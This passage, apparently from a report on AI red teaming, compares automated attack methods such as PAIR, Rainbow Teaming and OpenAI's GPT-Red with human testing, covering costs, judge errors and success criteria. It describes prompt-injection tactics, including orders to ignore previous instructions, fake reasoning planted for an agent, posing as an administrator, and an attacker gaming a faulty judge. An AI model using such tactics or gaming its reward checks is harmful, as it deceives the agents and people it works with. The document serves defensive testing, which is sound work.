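5. Use the score to improve the next attack, and repeat until the attempts run out.

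The main methods differ in what they do with the score.

### Refining a failed prompt

PAIR, which Feffer and colleagues used in their experiment on instructions, revises failed prompts based on the judge's score. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues give an attacking model a goal and a template that suggests a logical argument, an appeal to authority or role play. The attacking model writes a prompt and the target replies. If the judge scores the attack as a failure, the attacking model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, then writes a new prompt and a note on how to improve on the last one.

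For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel with up to three attempts in each, so PAIR sent at most 90 prompts. It jailbroke Vicuna, an open model, on 88 of the 100 goals, GPT-4 on 48 and Claude 2 on none. Another method, which searches for odd strings of characters, used about 256,000 queries per goal.

PAIR stops at its first success, so it doesn't show how many other attacks would have worked. It also handles each goal separately, so it could use the same trick on all 100 goals.

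### Filling a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search with a grid that pairs ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

At each step, the program takes a prompt from one cell and has a model rewrite it to fit another. A role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a misspelt prompt about fraud. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one. Otherwise it sends the new prompt to the target, and a judge compares the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the second cell. The cell then holds whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. The program also makes more attempts to improve cells whose prompts are weak.

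After 2,000 steps against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked. The similarity check mattered because the categories overlap and one good prompt can spread through the grid with minor changes. Without the check, success against Llama 2 rose to 99%, but a measure of repeated wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

### Training an attacker

PAIR and Rainbow Teaming improve the prompts without changing the attacking model. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model, making it more likely to produce prompts that earned a reward.

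*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) describes a method developed at OpenAI. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a question for the judge. If the goal is to make the target urge its user to exercise daily, for example, the judge answers whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker receives the goal and a simple example attack, writes its own version, and earns a reward that depends on the judge's answer. It then makes several more attempts at the same goal, earning more for those that differ from its earlier ones.

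### Training the attacker and the target together

In self-play, the target learns as well. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-Red, an attacking model it announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical round for prompt injection, the paper's main subject. Software picks a task, such as searching a user's email, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. It also picks a target model and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to a stranger. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it and submits a final version. The software checks that the attack obeys the rules, inserts it into the task and lets the target continue.

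GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal. The target earns a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Both improve in response to each other. A successful attack gives the target an example to learn from, and once the target has learned to resist it, the attack stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another.

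Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in smaller trial runs, where the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist one kind of attack. Early attacks were blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. Later ones imitated the target's private reasoning, so that the target mistook the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. (A separate team came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*.)

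In self-play, the attacker can still settle on a narrow class of attacks, as often happened when Wallace and colleagues trained one against a single target. They therefore used many targets, including some that were good at resisting different attacks, so the attacker had to look for each target's particular weakness.

### Why success and variety conflict

Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks on one goal and four succeed. A common training method, group-relative policy optimisation, gives each success a reward of 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Each success scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The four successes score the same whether they use four different tricks or one trick four times. If one trick works slightly more often than the rest, it gets more of the positive scores, so the attacker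 uses it more and the other tricks gradually disappear.

Rewarding novelty alone has the opposite fault, because the easiest way to be different is to write something useless. A simple remedy is to multiply the two:

reward = success × novelty

Here success is the judge's estimate of the probability that the attack worked. Novelty is 1 minus the attack's similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. The invented figures below show why multiplying the two works better than adding them.

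| Attack | Success | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar trick that nearly always works | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.095 |
| New idea that almost never works | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.019 |
| Fairly new idea that works half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |

The familiar trick still scores highest if we add the scores, but the third attack scores highest by a wide margin if we multiply them. Once the attacker has used the third attack, its novelty falls towards zero and the attacker has to try something else.

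Beutel and colleagues multiplied their rewards for this reason, though their formula had more terms. One term kept the first attempt close to the example attack. Another penalised length, because the attacker had learned to pad its prompts with arbitrary text to make them look original. They also measured novelty in a way that ignored the subject as far as possible. Otherwise, satirical articles about car theft and fraud would count as different attacks even though they use the same trick.

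### What the measurements show

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues compared several attackers on jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo. Success below is the share of attacks that drew a reply flagged as unsafe by OpenAI's moderation software. The variety scores are averages, and a score near 0 means the attacks were almost all alike.

| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
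| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier method with a novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. However, results differed widely between training runs, especially for the earlier novelty method. The variety scores were also only a rough guide. The earlier method's attacks scored higher for variety than the success-only attacker's but still looked fairly uniform to human readers.

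The attacks also had little to do with their goals. Half of the success reward came from the moderation software, which responded to any unsafe reply, and the attackers learned to earn that half. A team seeking advice on tax fraud would have recorded a success even if the reply was an insult. Only 3% of attacks from the repeated-attempt methods achieved their assigned goal.

Newer models also lose variety in their attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker trained alongside its target settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Existing fixes, which mostly work on the choice of individual words, didn't restore the variety.

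*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the effect with openly available models. After training, the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same goal was 61 to 63% of its starting value, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the three runs, variety increased at first, so a short trial could have missed the problem.

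In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause. In all 72 training updates from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. Rewarding success alone would therefore keep making the attacker's attacks less varied. Training the target as well only delayed the loss of variety. With a fixed target, variety fell to 50% of its original level after 12 updates and was at 52% after 24. When the target was also trained, variety was at 89% after 12 updates and 55% after 24.

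By the end of the run in which both models learned, 83 to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, but attacks with other openings succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had almost stopped using a large set of methods that worked about half the time, so a developer who relied on it would have seen few of them. Tava ran each condition only once, and no human checked the successes, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

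Rewarding the attacker for variety as well as success can help, but it makes training less predictable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), this slightly lowered the attacker's success rate on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, though, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

Training an attacker against many models, as Wallace and colleagues did, looks promising. They trained an early attacker against nine models, then tried each attack on the models it wasn't aimed at. The attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its methods to each model. This also fits Tava's results, since Tava's attackers faced only one target at a time. But Wallace and colleagues give no variety score for the finished GPT-Red, and they base their claim that its attacks are diverse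 on reading examples.

### What automated attackers still miss

All four methods start from a goal that a person or another program has chosen, so they can miss harms that nobody included. Rainbow Teaming searches a grid with ten kinds of harm and doesn't add others. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* offers more than 45 attack strategies but acknowledges that no fixed catalogue can be complete. Beutel and colleagues found that a language model could easily extend a list of goals when they asked for 200 at a time, but the new goals tend to resemble the examples in the request. An attacker working through a list of crimes, for instance, would probably never test for the bad advice that users often flag.

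Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red missed. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI sometimes has people supply an attack and then uses GPT-Red to find variations of it. This is sensible because GPT-Red can keep trying variations but has to be given its goals.

A trained attacker learns to do whatever earns the reward, including exploiting the judge's errors. In one exercise by Wallace and colleagues, the target was not allowed to use emoji or pictograms, and a simple program checked its replies. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The program mistook the Chinese characters for forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack, although the target had done nothing harmful. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common.

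Fixed judges can be wrong even without that pressure. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to search for prompts that get models to help with cyberattacks. The automatic judge counted every attack as successful against all four targets, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94%. In another of their tests, one judge found 66 successful prompts out of 1,000 and a different judge found eight. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* warns that automatic judges can share the biases of the models they assess, so both may overlook the same harm. The section on judging covers how to measure these errors.

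**Cultural knowledge.** An attacking model can write in dozens of languages but may still miss what would cause offence or danger where people speak them. Its goals often come from English collections, and Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still limited to English. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a Chinese test collection that revealed weaknesses English-centred collections had missed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists regional politics and languages among the subjects for which the company recruits outside experts. Even a perfect search algorithm would not supply that knowledge, because someone has to recognise a harm before the program can be rewarded for finding it.

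**Conversations and images.** MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would manage easily. It is also weaker with images, though it can already produce some convincing ones, including a coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training in both areas, and in getting chatbots to break their content rules. They plan to add more.

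The other three methods, as published, barely test multi-turn conversations. PAIR's attacker has the whole exchange in its context, but the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. Rainbow Teaming also sends single prompts, and the repeated attempts in Beutel and colleagues' method are separate attacks. A report that describes such a method as "multi-step" or "iterative" may therefore contain no multi-turn tests.

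### Criteria for generated tests

Schwartz and colleagues call for agreed criteria for generated tests but don't propose any. The failures above suggest that a generated test should be valid, realistic, distinct, reproducible and severe enough to matter.

| Criterion | Requirement | What a program can check | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The attack stays within the threat model and achieves its stated goal | Whether the attacker changed only permitted text, and whether the judge's answer matches the goal | Write the rules and read a sample of the results |
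| Realistic | A real user or attacker could plausibly do the same | Length, format and similarity to real conversations | Decide what people in that setting would do |
| Distinct | The attack reveals something that the others don't | Similarity in meaning and in tactics | Name the tactics and spot superficial differences |
| Reproducible | The failure recurs when someone repeats the attack | Success over many fresh attempts | Decide how rare a failure can be and still count |
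| Severe | The reply could cause meaningful harm | A score against a written scale | Judge the harm, with specialists where needed |

GPT-Red's training already checks whether attacks are valid. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that each exercise has its own threat model, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. The check must also cover the goal, because most of the successful attacks in Beutel and colleagues' experiment would have failed such a check.

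**Realism** is harder to automate, partly because it depends on the threat model. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that don't resemble plausible conversations. This suits tests for harm to ordinary users, but a determined attacker can paste in any text. Comparing generated attacks with conversations flagged by real users can reveal gaps, as it did for Weidinger and colleagues. The most direct check is to try an attack on a deployed system with its owner's permission. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then posed as an administrator to the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

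**Distinctness** needs more than one measure. A team could sort its successful attacks by tactic, then divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares. Ten equally common tactics score 10, but a list of 16 tactics scores only 1.4 if one makes up 85% of the attacks and the others make up 1% each. In one of Tava's runs, this score would have risen from 2.5 to 3.6 even though the attacks within each tactic became much more alike. A measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed in the later runs, so it would have missed the narrowing too. People should therefore read examples from each group and count them as one problem if a single repair would stop them all.

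**Reproducibility** has to be tested by sending a successful prompt again, because a long search will produce some successes by chance. Suppose a target gives a harmful reply 1% of the time at random, whatever the wording. An attacker that sends 90 prompts, PAIR's limit, would have about a 60% chance of at least one success. If the team then sent the successful prompt 20 more times, it would most likely get no more harmful replies. The failure may still matter in a popular product, but the report should describe it as a rare random failure rather than a reliable jailbreak, because the two may need different fixes.

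**Severity** takes the most expert knowledge to judge. Wallace and colleagues score replies by how close they come to the most harmful possible answer, and they reject attacks that supply the dangerous material and only ask for a translation. These rules remove many trivial successes, but they can't be used to determine whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. OpenAI warned in 2024 that judging replies will take more expertise as models become more capable.

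People can't apply these criteria to everything a program produces. Tava's three original runs recorded 28,012 successful attacks, and reading them at one minute each would take 467 hours. A team could instead let programs remove invalid attacks, repeat the rest and group them by tactic. Specialists could then read a few from each group and every attack with potentially grave consequences. They should also read some of the attacks that the judge marked as failures, since a judge that doesn't detect a harm will mark the attack as a failure.

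## Human and automated testing compared on results and cost

Automated attackers produce far more replies than people can read, so reviewing them can make testing expensive even when the attacks are cheap. It is also hard to tell whether programs find more problems than people do, because studies comparing them usually give the two sides different amounts of practice, time or information.

### The Crucible study

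The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025 in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). In a typical challenge, a chatbot guards secret text and the user tries to extract it by typing into a chat window or writing a program that sends the attacks. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible and also makes automated red-teaming tools.

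Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of user-challenge pairs and manual approaches in 47.6%. A pair is one user and one challenge, and it counted as a success if the user ever solved the challenge, however many attempts it took. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

Users automated their attacks in 347 of 6,627 pairings, or 5.2%. Mulla and colleagues misdescribe this figure, once as the share of users who automated and once as the share of attacks. Automation's share of attacks must have been much larger, because programs sent far more attacks per session than people did.

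The users who automated didn't simply pick easier challenges. If they had matched the manual success rate on each challenge they tried, they would have succeeded about 48% of the time, almost exactly the overall manual rate. Automation also had a higher success rate than manual attempts on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often only a few users had automated their attempts.

Differences in skill may explain part of the gap. Users chose their own method, and someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than a casual visitor.

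Persistence probably explains some of it too, partly because of how the researchers labelled the sessions. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used software and language models to help classify the rest. A visitor who gave up after five tries therefore usually counted as a manual failure. Such visitors were common, since half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer in total and 41% never solved anything.

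Programs also have the advantage of persistence. One program got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. But a company can't use the study to estimate how much its own testers would gain by automating. That would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to each method and gave them equal time.

When people solved a challenge manually, they were usually faster than those who used automation. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes for manual users and 11.6 minutes for those who used automation. Mulla and colleagues say manual users were 5.2 times faster, but these medians imply 7.7. They warn that the comparison favours manual users, because users don't write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

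They also suggest that people do well at creative tasks and programs at systematic search. The results for individual challenges don't fit that pattern neatly. On one that the researchers classed as systematic, people took 3.9 minutes and programs took 25.8.

Mulla and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach in which people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, but their data offer little direct support for this. Users who combined manual and automated sessions on a challenge succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. The hybrid users may have done worse because many turned to a program only after failing by hand, so they automated the challenges they found hardest.

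Automation is also cheaper on Crucible than it usually is, because the website can check automatically whether a user has found the secret, so nobody has to read the replies. Each challenge has a single goal, so the study can't show whether people or programs find more kinds of failure.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI's comparison from July 2026 looks much more decisive. It reused a prompt-injection contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that contest, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking someone's email, and let the attacker fill in one piece of text that the agent would read. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, give no sign of it in its final reply.

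OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally and had GPT-Red, a model it trained to carry out attacks, write new attacks on GPT-5.1, one of the contest's targets. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone in the contest succeeded, because Dziemian and colleagues report that every model, including GPT-5.1, failed in at least 35% of the scenarios it faced. The 13% is more likely an average over individual human attacks, whereas GPT-Red could test many drafts before submitting one, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing. That difference alone can produce a very large gap. If each attack had an independent 13% chance of working, an attacker who could try 13 and keep the best would succeed in 84% of scenarios. Real attacks aren't independent, so reaching 84% would take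 more than 13 attempts.

People could also test their attacks and see how the agent responded, but GPT-Red could get more detailed feedback. Its testing tool returned the target's actions, judge models' assessments and data on how likely the target had been to choose each word. The human contestants also divided their effort among 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. Wallace and colleagues don't report in the main text of their preprint how much time or how many attempts the human figure represents, so readers can't compare the two sides on an equal budget.

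In the preprint, GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests. Feedback therefore seems to explain a good part of the gap between GPT-Red and people, and training explains some of the rest.

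The contest also supplied the scenarios and the harmful goals, which are among the hardest things for a red team to think of. The result is good evidence that a trained attacker with plenty of feedback can write prompt injections more reliably than a typical contestant, but not that it would have picked the email assistant as a target on its own.

### Where people did better

In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, experienced red teamers using whole conversations beat six automated attacks that sent single prompts. Those programs were much weaker than GPT-Red, so we can infer little from the result about the best automated attackers of late 2026. But GPT-Red is still weak at attacking through conversations, and MIT Technology Review reports that people still find attacks it misses.

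People can also invent attacks that work across many scenarios and models. In the contest, one family of attacks told the agent that it was inside a simulation. With only small changes, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such families, and in four of them every attack came from a single contestant. An average success rate doesn't show these contributions, because original and copied attacks count equally toward it.

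Automated testing can also find effective attacks. The most successful tactic in the human contest was to plant fake reasoning that the agent would mistake for its own, and GPT-Red learned the same tactic during training.

A fair test would let skilled people and strong programs adapt their attacks to the same defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) comes close to this design, combining human red teaming with three kinds of automated attack, based on reinforcement learning, search and calculations inside the model. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that attackers who adapt can easily defeat defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Comparing people with a fixed list of old attacks therefore underrates what automation can do.

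### What an exercise costs

Ofcom's fictional exercise is heavily automated but still needs a team of 12: an AI specialist, a specialist in eating disorders and ten technologists.

| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team, setting the scope and developing scenarios | 43 |
| Attacking | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

If a new tool did all the attacking instantly and for free, the exercise would still take 88 person-days. The 38% saving is useful, but far smaller than one might expect from the speed of the attacks.

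Pay depends mostly on expertise. Ofcom reports that OpenAI apparently paid the experts who tested GPT-4 about $100 an hour, while Anthropic paid crowdworkers $15 to $20. At $100 an hour, OpenAI's 50 experts would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000, depending on their hours. Ofcom's 143 days would cost about $114,000 at the same rate.

Ofcom leaves out computing costs because it expects them to be small for most services. It estimates that the exercise needs at least four A100 chips, processors widely used for AI. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, running all four nonstop for the five days of attacking would cost $960, less than 1% of the labour cost. But Ofcom warns that computing can cost ten times as much or more if the model needs several linked computers.

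A contest's prize money can understate the cost of human attacks. The $40,000 prize fund works out at about 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per successful attack, but these figures leave out the organisers' work, the computing and the hours of contestants who won nothing. Many of the successful attacks were also near-copies of one another, so the cost per distinct attack was higher.

GPT-Red's cost is harder to assess. Each attack may be cheap to generate, but training the model took about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest training runs of that type. OpenAI can spread that expense over many future tests, but other companies can't use GPT-Red.

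### From "weeks to hours"

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, another Dreadnode paper, describes an agent meant to cut red teaming from weeks to hours. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, writes the code and reports the results. In a case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, for about three hours, and nobody had to write any code.

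The three hours were measured, but nobody timed a team doing the same work with older tools to confirm the "weeks." The paper also acknowledges that it didn't compare the agent's choice of strategy with an expert's. The test was small, using three of the system's more than 45 attack strategies and four of its more than 450 ways of altering a prompt. According to the paper's limitations section, a full assessment would take days.

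The three hours also don't include careful human review. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and it counted 401 full successes and 20 partial ones. Reading those 421 replies at five minutes each would take 35 hours, nearly 12 times as long as the run.

The headline results need checking too. The paper reports an 85% attack success rate, but 401 successes in 674 attacks is 59.5%. The 85% may be the share of goals that the agent achieved at least once, since 58 of its 68 goals would be 85%. The system also reports 573 "findings", which is 152 more than the full and partial successes combined. It rated exactly 152 findings as low severity, so these were apparently refusals. A company that trusted the dashboard could spend days discussing them as failures.

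The tool probably saves time. Writing code to connect attacks, targets and judges is tedious, and an agent that does it well lets testers spend more time on the target. The evidence that the tool reduces setup work is much stronger than the evidence that it cuts weeks of work to hours.

### Cost per finding

Whether automation is cheaper per finding can depend on the cost of reviewing the replies it flags and on how many distinct findings the review confirms. In an invented example, a manual team spends 100 hours at $100 an hour and reports 25 distinct findings, so each costs $400. An automated exercise spends $500 on computing and flags 400 replies as possible failures. A reviewer paid $100 an hour spends five minutes on each reply, which adds $3,333. If the review confirms 10 distinct findings, each costs about $383.

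In general, the cost of an automated finding is:

(computing + flagged replies × review time × hourly pay) ÷ distinct findings

The two methods cost nearly the same here, although the automated attacks themselves cost only $500. Review makes up 87% of the automated total. Small changes to the assumptions can easily change which method is cheaper:

| Change to the automated exercise | Total cost | Distinct findings | Cost per finding |
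|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,833 | 10 | $383 |
| Computing is free | $3,333 | 10 | $333 |
| An engineer spends 16 hours setting it up | $5,433 | 10 | $543 |
| Each review takes 10 minutes | $7,167 | 10 | $717 |
| Half of the findings turn out to be duplicates | $3,833 | 5 | $767 |
| Software groups similar replies, so people read only 100 | $1,333 | 10 | $133 |

Making computing free would save only $50 per finding, and adding 15 seconds to each review would eliminate automation's advantage over the manual team. Grouping the replies saves by far the most, provided the software doesn't group a new failure with an old one.

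**Review** often takes longer than five minutes per reply. Ofcom says audio and video take longer to check than text, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* says that for some of its goals only a specialist could tell whether a reply was really harmful. Reviewers also get tired, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing. Even at five minutes each, the 400 replies would take 33 hours, so the team in the example should probably hire a second reviewer.

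Reading a sample of replies is much cheaper than reading them all, and it can estimate the overall attack success rate. For *FERRET* (2026), an automated method that attacks in conversations and with images, people labelled 1,000 examples and found a 27.4% success rate, in line with the automatic result. A sample of that size gives the overall rate to within about three percentage points, but it doesn't show which of the unread replies contain failures to fix.

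Automated testing often produces duplicates because a program that finds a successful trick tends to repeat it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore builds requirements for variety and coverage into the search and uses novelty to help rank the findings. Human testers also produce duplicates. If five of the manual team's 25 findings were duplicates, its cost per distinct finding would be $500 instead of $400.

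The case for automation gets stronger as a system becomes more robust, at least for failures that a program can recognise. On Crucible's most heavily attacked challenge, 311 users made 55,201 attempts and only 14 of the users solved it, which is nearly 4,000 attempts per solver. At two minutes each, those 4,000 attempts would take one person about 130 hours. A program could make them quickly, and there would be very few successes to review.

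Automation also makes retesting after an update cheaper, though the saving is smaller than it seems. A program can resend every old attack after each update for little more than the cost of computing. But a person could retest the manual team's 25 findings in about four hours, at 10 minutes each, for $417. Both checks cover only failures that the team already knows about. To search for new ones, the team would have to pay again for most of the original exercise, including the review.

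Cost per finding also treats all findings as equal. A cheap method that finds ten rude jokes is a poor substitute for an expensive one that finds a leak of customer records. Overlap between the methods matters too. If four of the program's 10 findings were also among the manual team's 25, adding the program would produce six new findings at $639 each. That could still be worth the price if people would never have found those six failures. A company can learn how much the methods overlap only by running both on the same system at least once and comparing the findings.

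### Dividing the work

OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed testing, and plans to keep human testers alongside GPT-Red. No experiment has yet shown which mix works best, so the division of work below is based on the strengths and costs above.

People should choose which harms to test for and define the threat model, then attack the system by hand for a while before automating. Crucible's quick manual solutions suggest that manual testing finds the easy failures quickly. It also teaches the team what a failure looks like in this product.

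Programs should take over repetitive work, such as varying an attack that a person devised or searching at length for a weakness in a robust target. They can also rerun the successful attacks and group them before anyone reads them.

People are needed again for review, and then to look for new kinds of attack where the program failed. In Crucible, many users may have automated only after getting stuck. That is reasonable, but a team should also try running the program first and having people take over where it gets stuck, since their time might be most useful there.

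The budget should follow the same logic. In the invented example, a team with another $1,000 could triple its computing or buy 10 more hours of a person's time. The extra computing would probably produce hundreds more flagged replies that nobody had time to read. Ten hours spent improving how replies are grouped could lower the cost of every later exercise.

### Options for small organisations

A small company can't run an exercise like Ofcom's, but Ofcom says red teaming can be as modest as one person looking at a handful of harms. The company can save the most by not repeating the model developer's work. It can ask the developer for the results of earlier tests, then focus on what its own product adds, such as the system prompt, the company's documents and the tools the model can use.

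**Open-source tools** have no licence fee, but they still take paid labour to run. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes three well-known ones: PyRIT from Microsoft, Garak from NVIDIA, and Promptfoo. They include ready-made attacks and ways to score the replies, but someone has to configure them, choose suitable attacks and interpret the output. A company without an engineer to spare may do better to pay first for 20 hours of careful manual testing than to spend 20 hours setting up a free tool. Dreadnode's agent is meant to remove this work, but it requires access to Dreadnode's platform.

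**Shared test sets** save a company from writing its own prompts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard framework for comparing automated attacks and models' refusals. It is a useful first check, but a good score proves little because the framework is nearly three years old and developers know it well.

Dziemian and colleagues have published their contest software and 95 attacks that worked on an open model from Qwen. None of those 95 worked on any of the closed models, so a company whose product uses a closed model would learn almost nothing by replaying them. It would learn more by requesting a test against all 2,679 successful attacks, which the organisers offer, or by trying new attacks with the published software.

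**Pooled exercises** spread the cost of finding new attacks. Ten companies sharing a $40,000 prize fund would each pay $4,000, plus a share of the organising and review costs. The organisers of the prompt-injection contest gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models. Small companies could use the same arrangement if they didn't want competitors to see their weaknesses. Singapore's challenges brought together testers from many countries to test the same systems, covering a range of languages that few small companies could afford to test alone.

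A company can also pay outsiders for each flaw they find instead of by the hour. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, did this with the security company HackerOne to test its image tools. It gave the testers about 100 descriptions of forbidden images to try to produce. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team as saying that many of the testers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. A company that does this still has to read every report, including the wrong and repeated ones. It also has to give outsiders permission to attack, which the section on disclosure covers.

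Pooling works best for failures that many products share, such as a model's weakness to a certain kind of prompt injection. It won't reveal problems specific to one company, such as an assistant that can open the payroll folder. A small company that joins a pooled exercise should therefore reserve some staff time to test its own data and permissions, which outsiders are unlikely to test unless asked.

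## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Reviewers need a more specific rule than "harmful" for deciding whether a flagged reply is a failure, because people who agree that a chatbot shouldn't do harm can still disagree about a particular reply. If a chatbot explains how pickpockets work, for example, one reviewer may think the reply helps thieves, while another may think it helps tourists avoid being robbed.

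Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success criteria from the judge that applies them. A team wants to know how often attacks on the target meet the criteria, but it sees only how often the judge reports that they do. The criteria also have to concern something that matters, because a precise rule, such as counting any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure, can still be useless.

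*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that they often took their criteria for a successful attack from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them. The paper also scored the same replies in eight ways, and in one comparison the scoring method changed which model looked more robust. This test used English prompts, two models and one human annotator, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

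### Ten prompts about politics

The prompts can be as badly defined as the criteria. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared jailbreaks using 160 prompts, each meant to break a rule from AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. For example, one prompt listed under adult content asked for tips on using dating apps.

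They then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the policy that OpenAI probably had at the time. It banned political campaigning and lobbying, including making campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. One prompt asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and complying with it would have clearly violated the policy. Seven others were borderline and two were harmless.

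Several prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without naming a candidate or a group of voters. A model could answer "yes, tell me more" without writing any campaign material. Llama 3 answered some of these prompts in roughly that way, and it refused the one request that was a clear violation.

A model that complied with all ten prompts would have an attack success rate of 10% if only the one clear violation counted, and 80% if the seven borderline ones counted too. Chu and colleagues reported rates over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

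The split into one, seven and two is also debatable. One user asked Llama 3 for many posts promoting their campaign. Chouldechova and colleagues classed the request as harmless, partly because Llama 3 replied by asking for details. Another reader could see the request as a clear attempt to get campaign material and consider only the reply harmless.

### From a policy to a rule

A team could turn the same policy into criteria like these:

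| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibited behaviour | The reply contains campaign text written for a particular group of voters |
| Context | The rule covers real elections, but not fiction, history or explanations of how campaigns work |
| Severity | Medium for one tailored message, high for hundreds ready to send, critical for lies about how or when to vote |
| Borderline examples | An offer to help passes, and so does a generic template that any candidate could use |
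| Disagreement | Two reviewers score separately, a third decides, and the report states how often they split |

Some of these choices are debatable. OpenAI's policy also banned "facilitating" campaigning, so a company might reasonably count a reply as a failure even if it only lists the steps for building a lobbying tool. It's better to debate such choices before the test, when nobody knows which answer would make the product look good.

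**Severity** depends on what the reply adds to what an attacker already has. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A severity score needs a date because the same help can become less useful to attackers over time. In one of the scale's examples, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021, would have been serious back then but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

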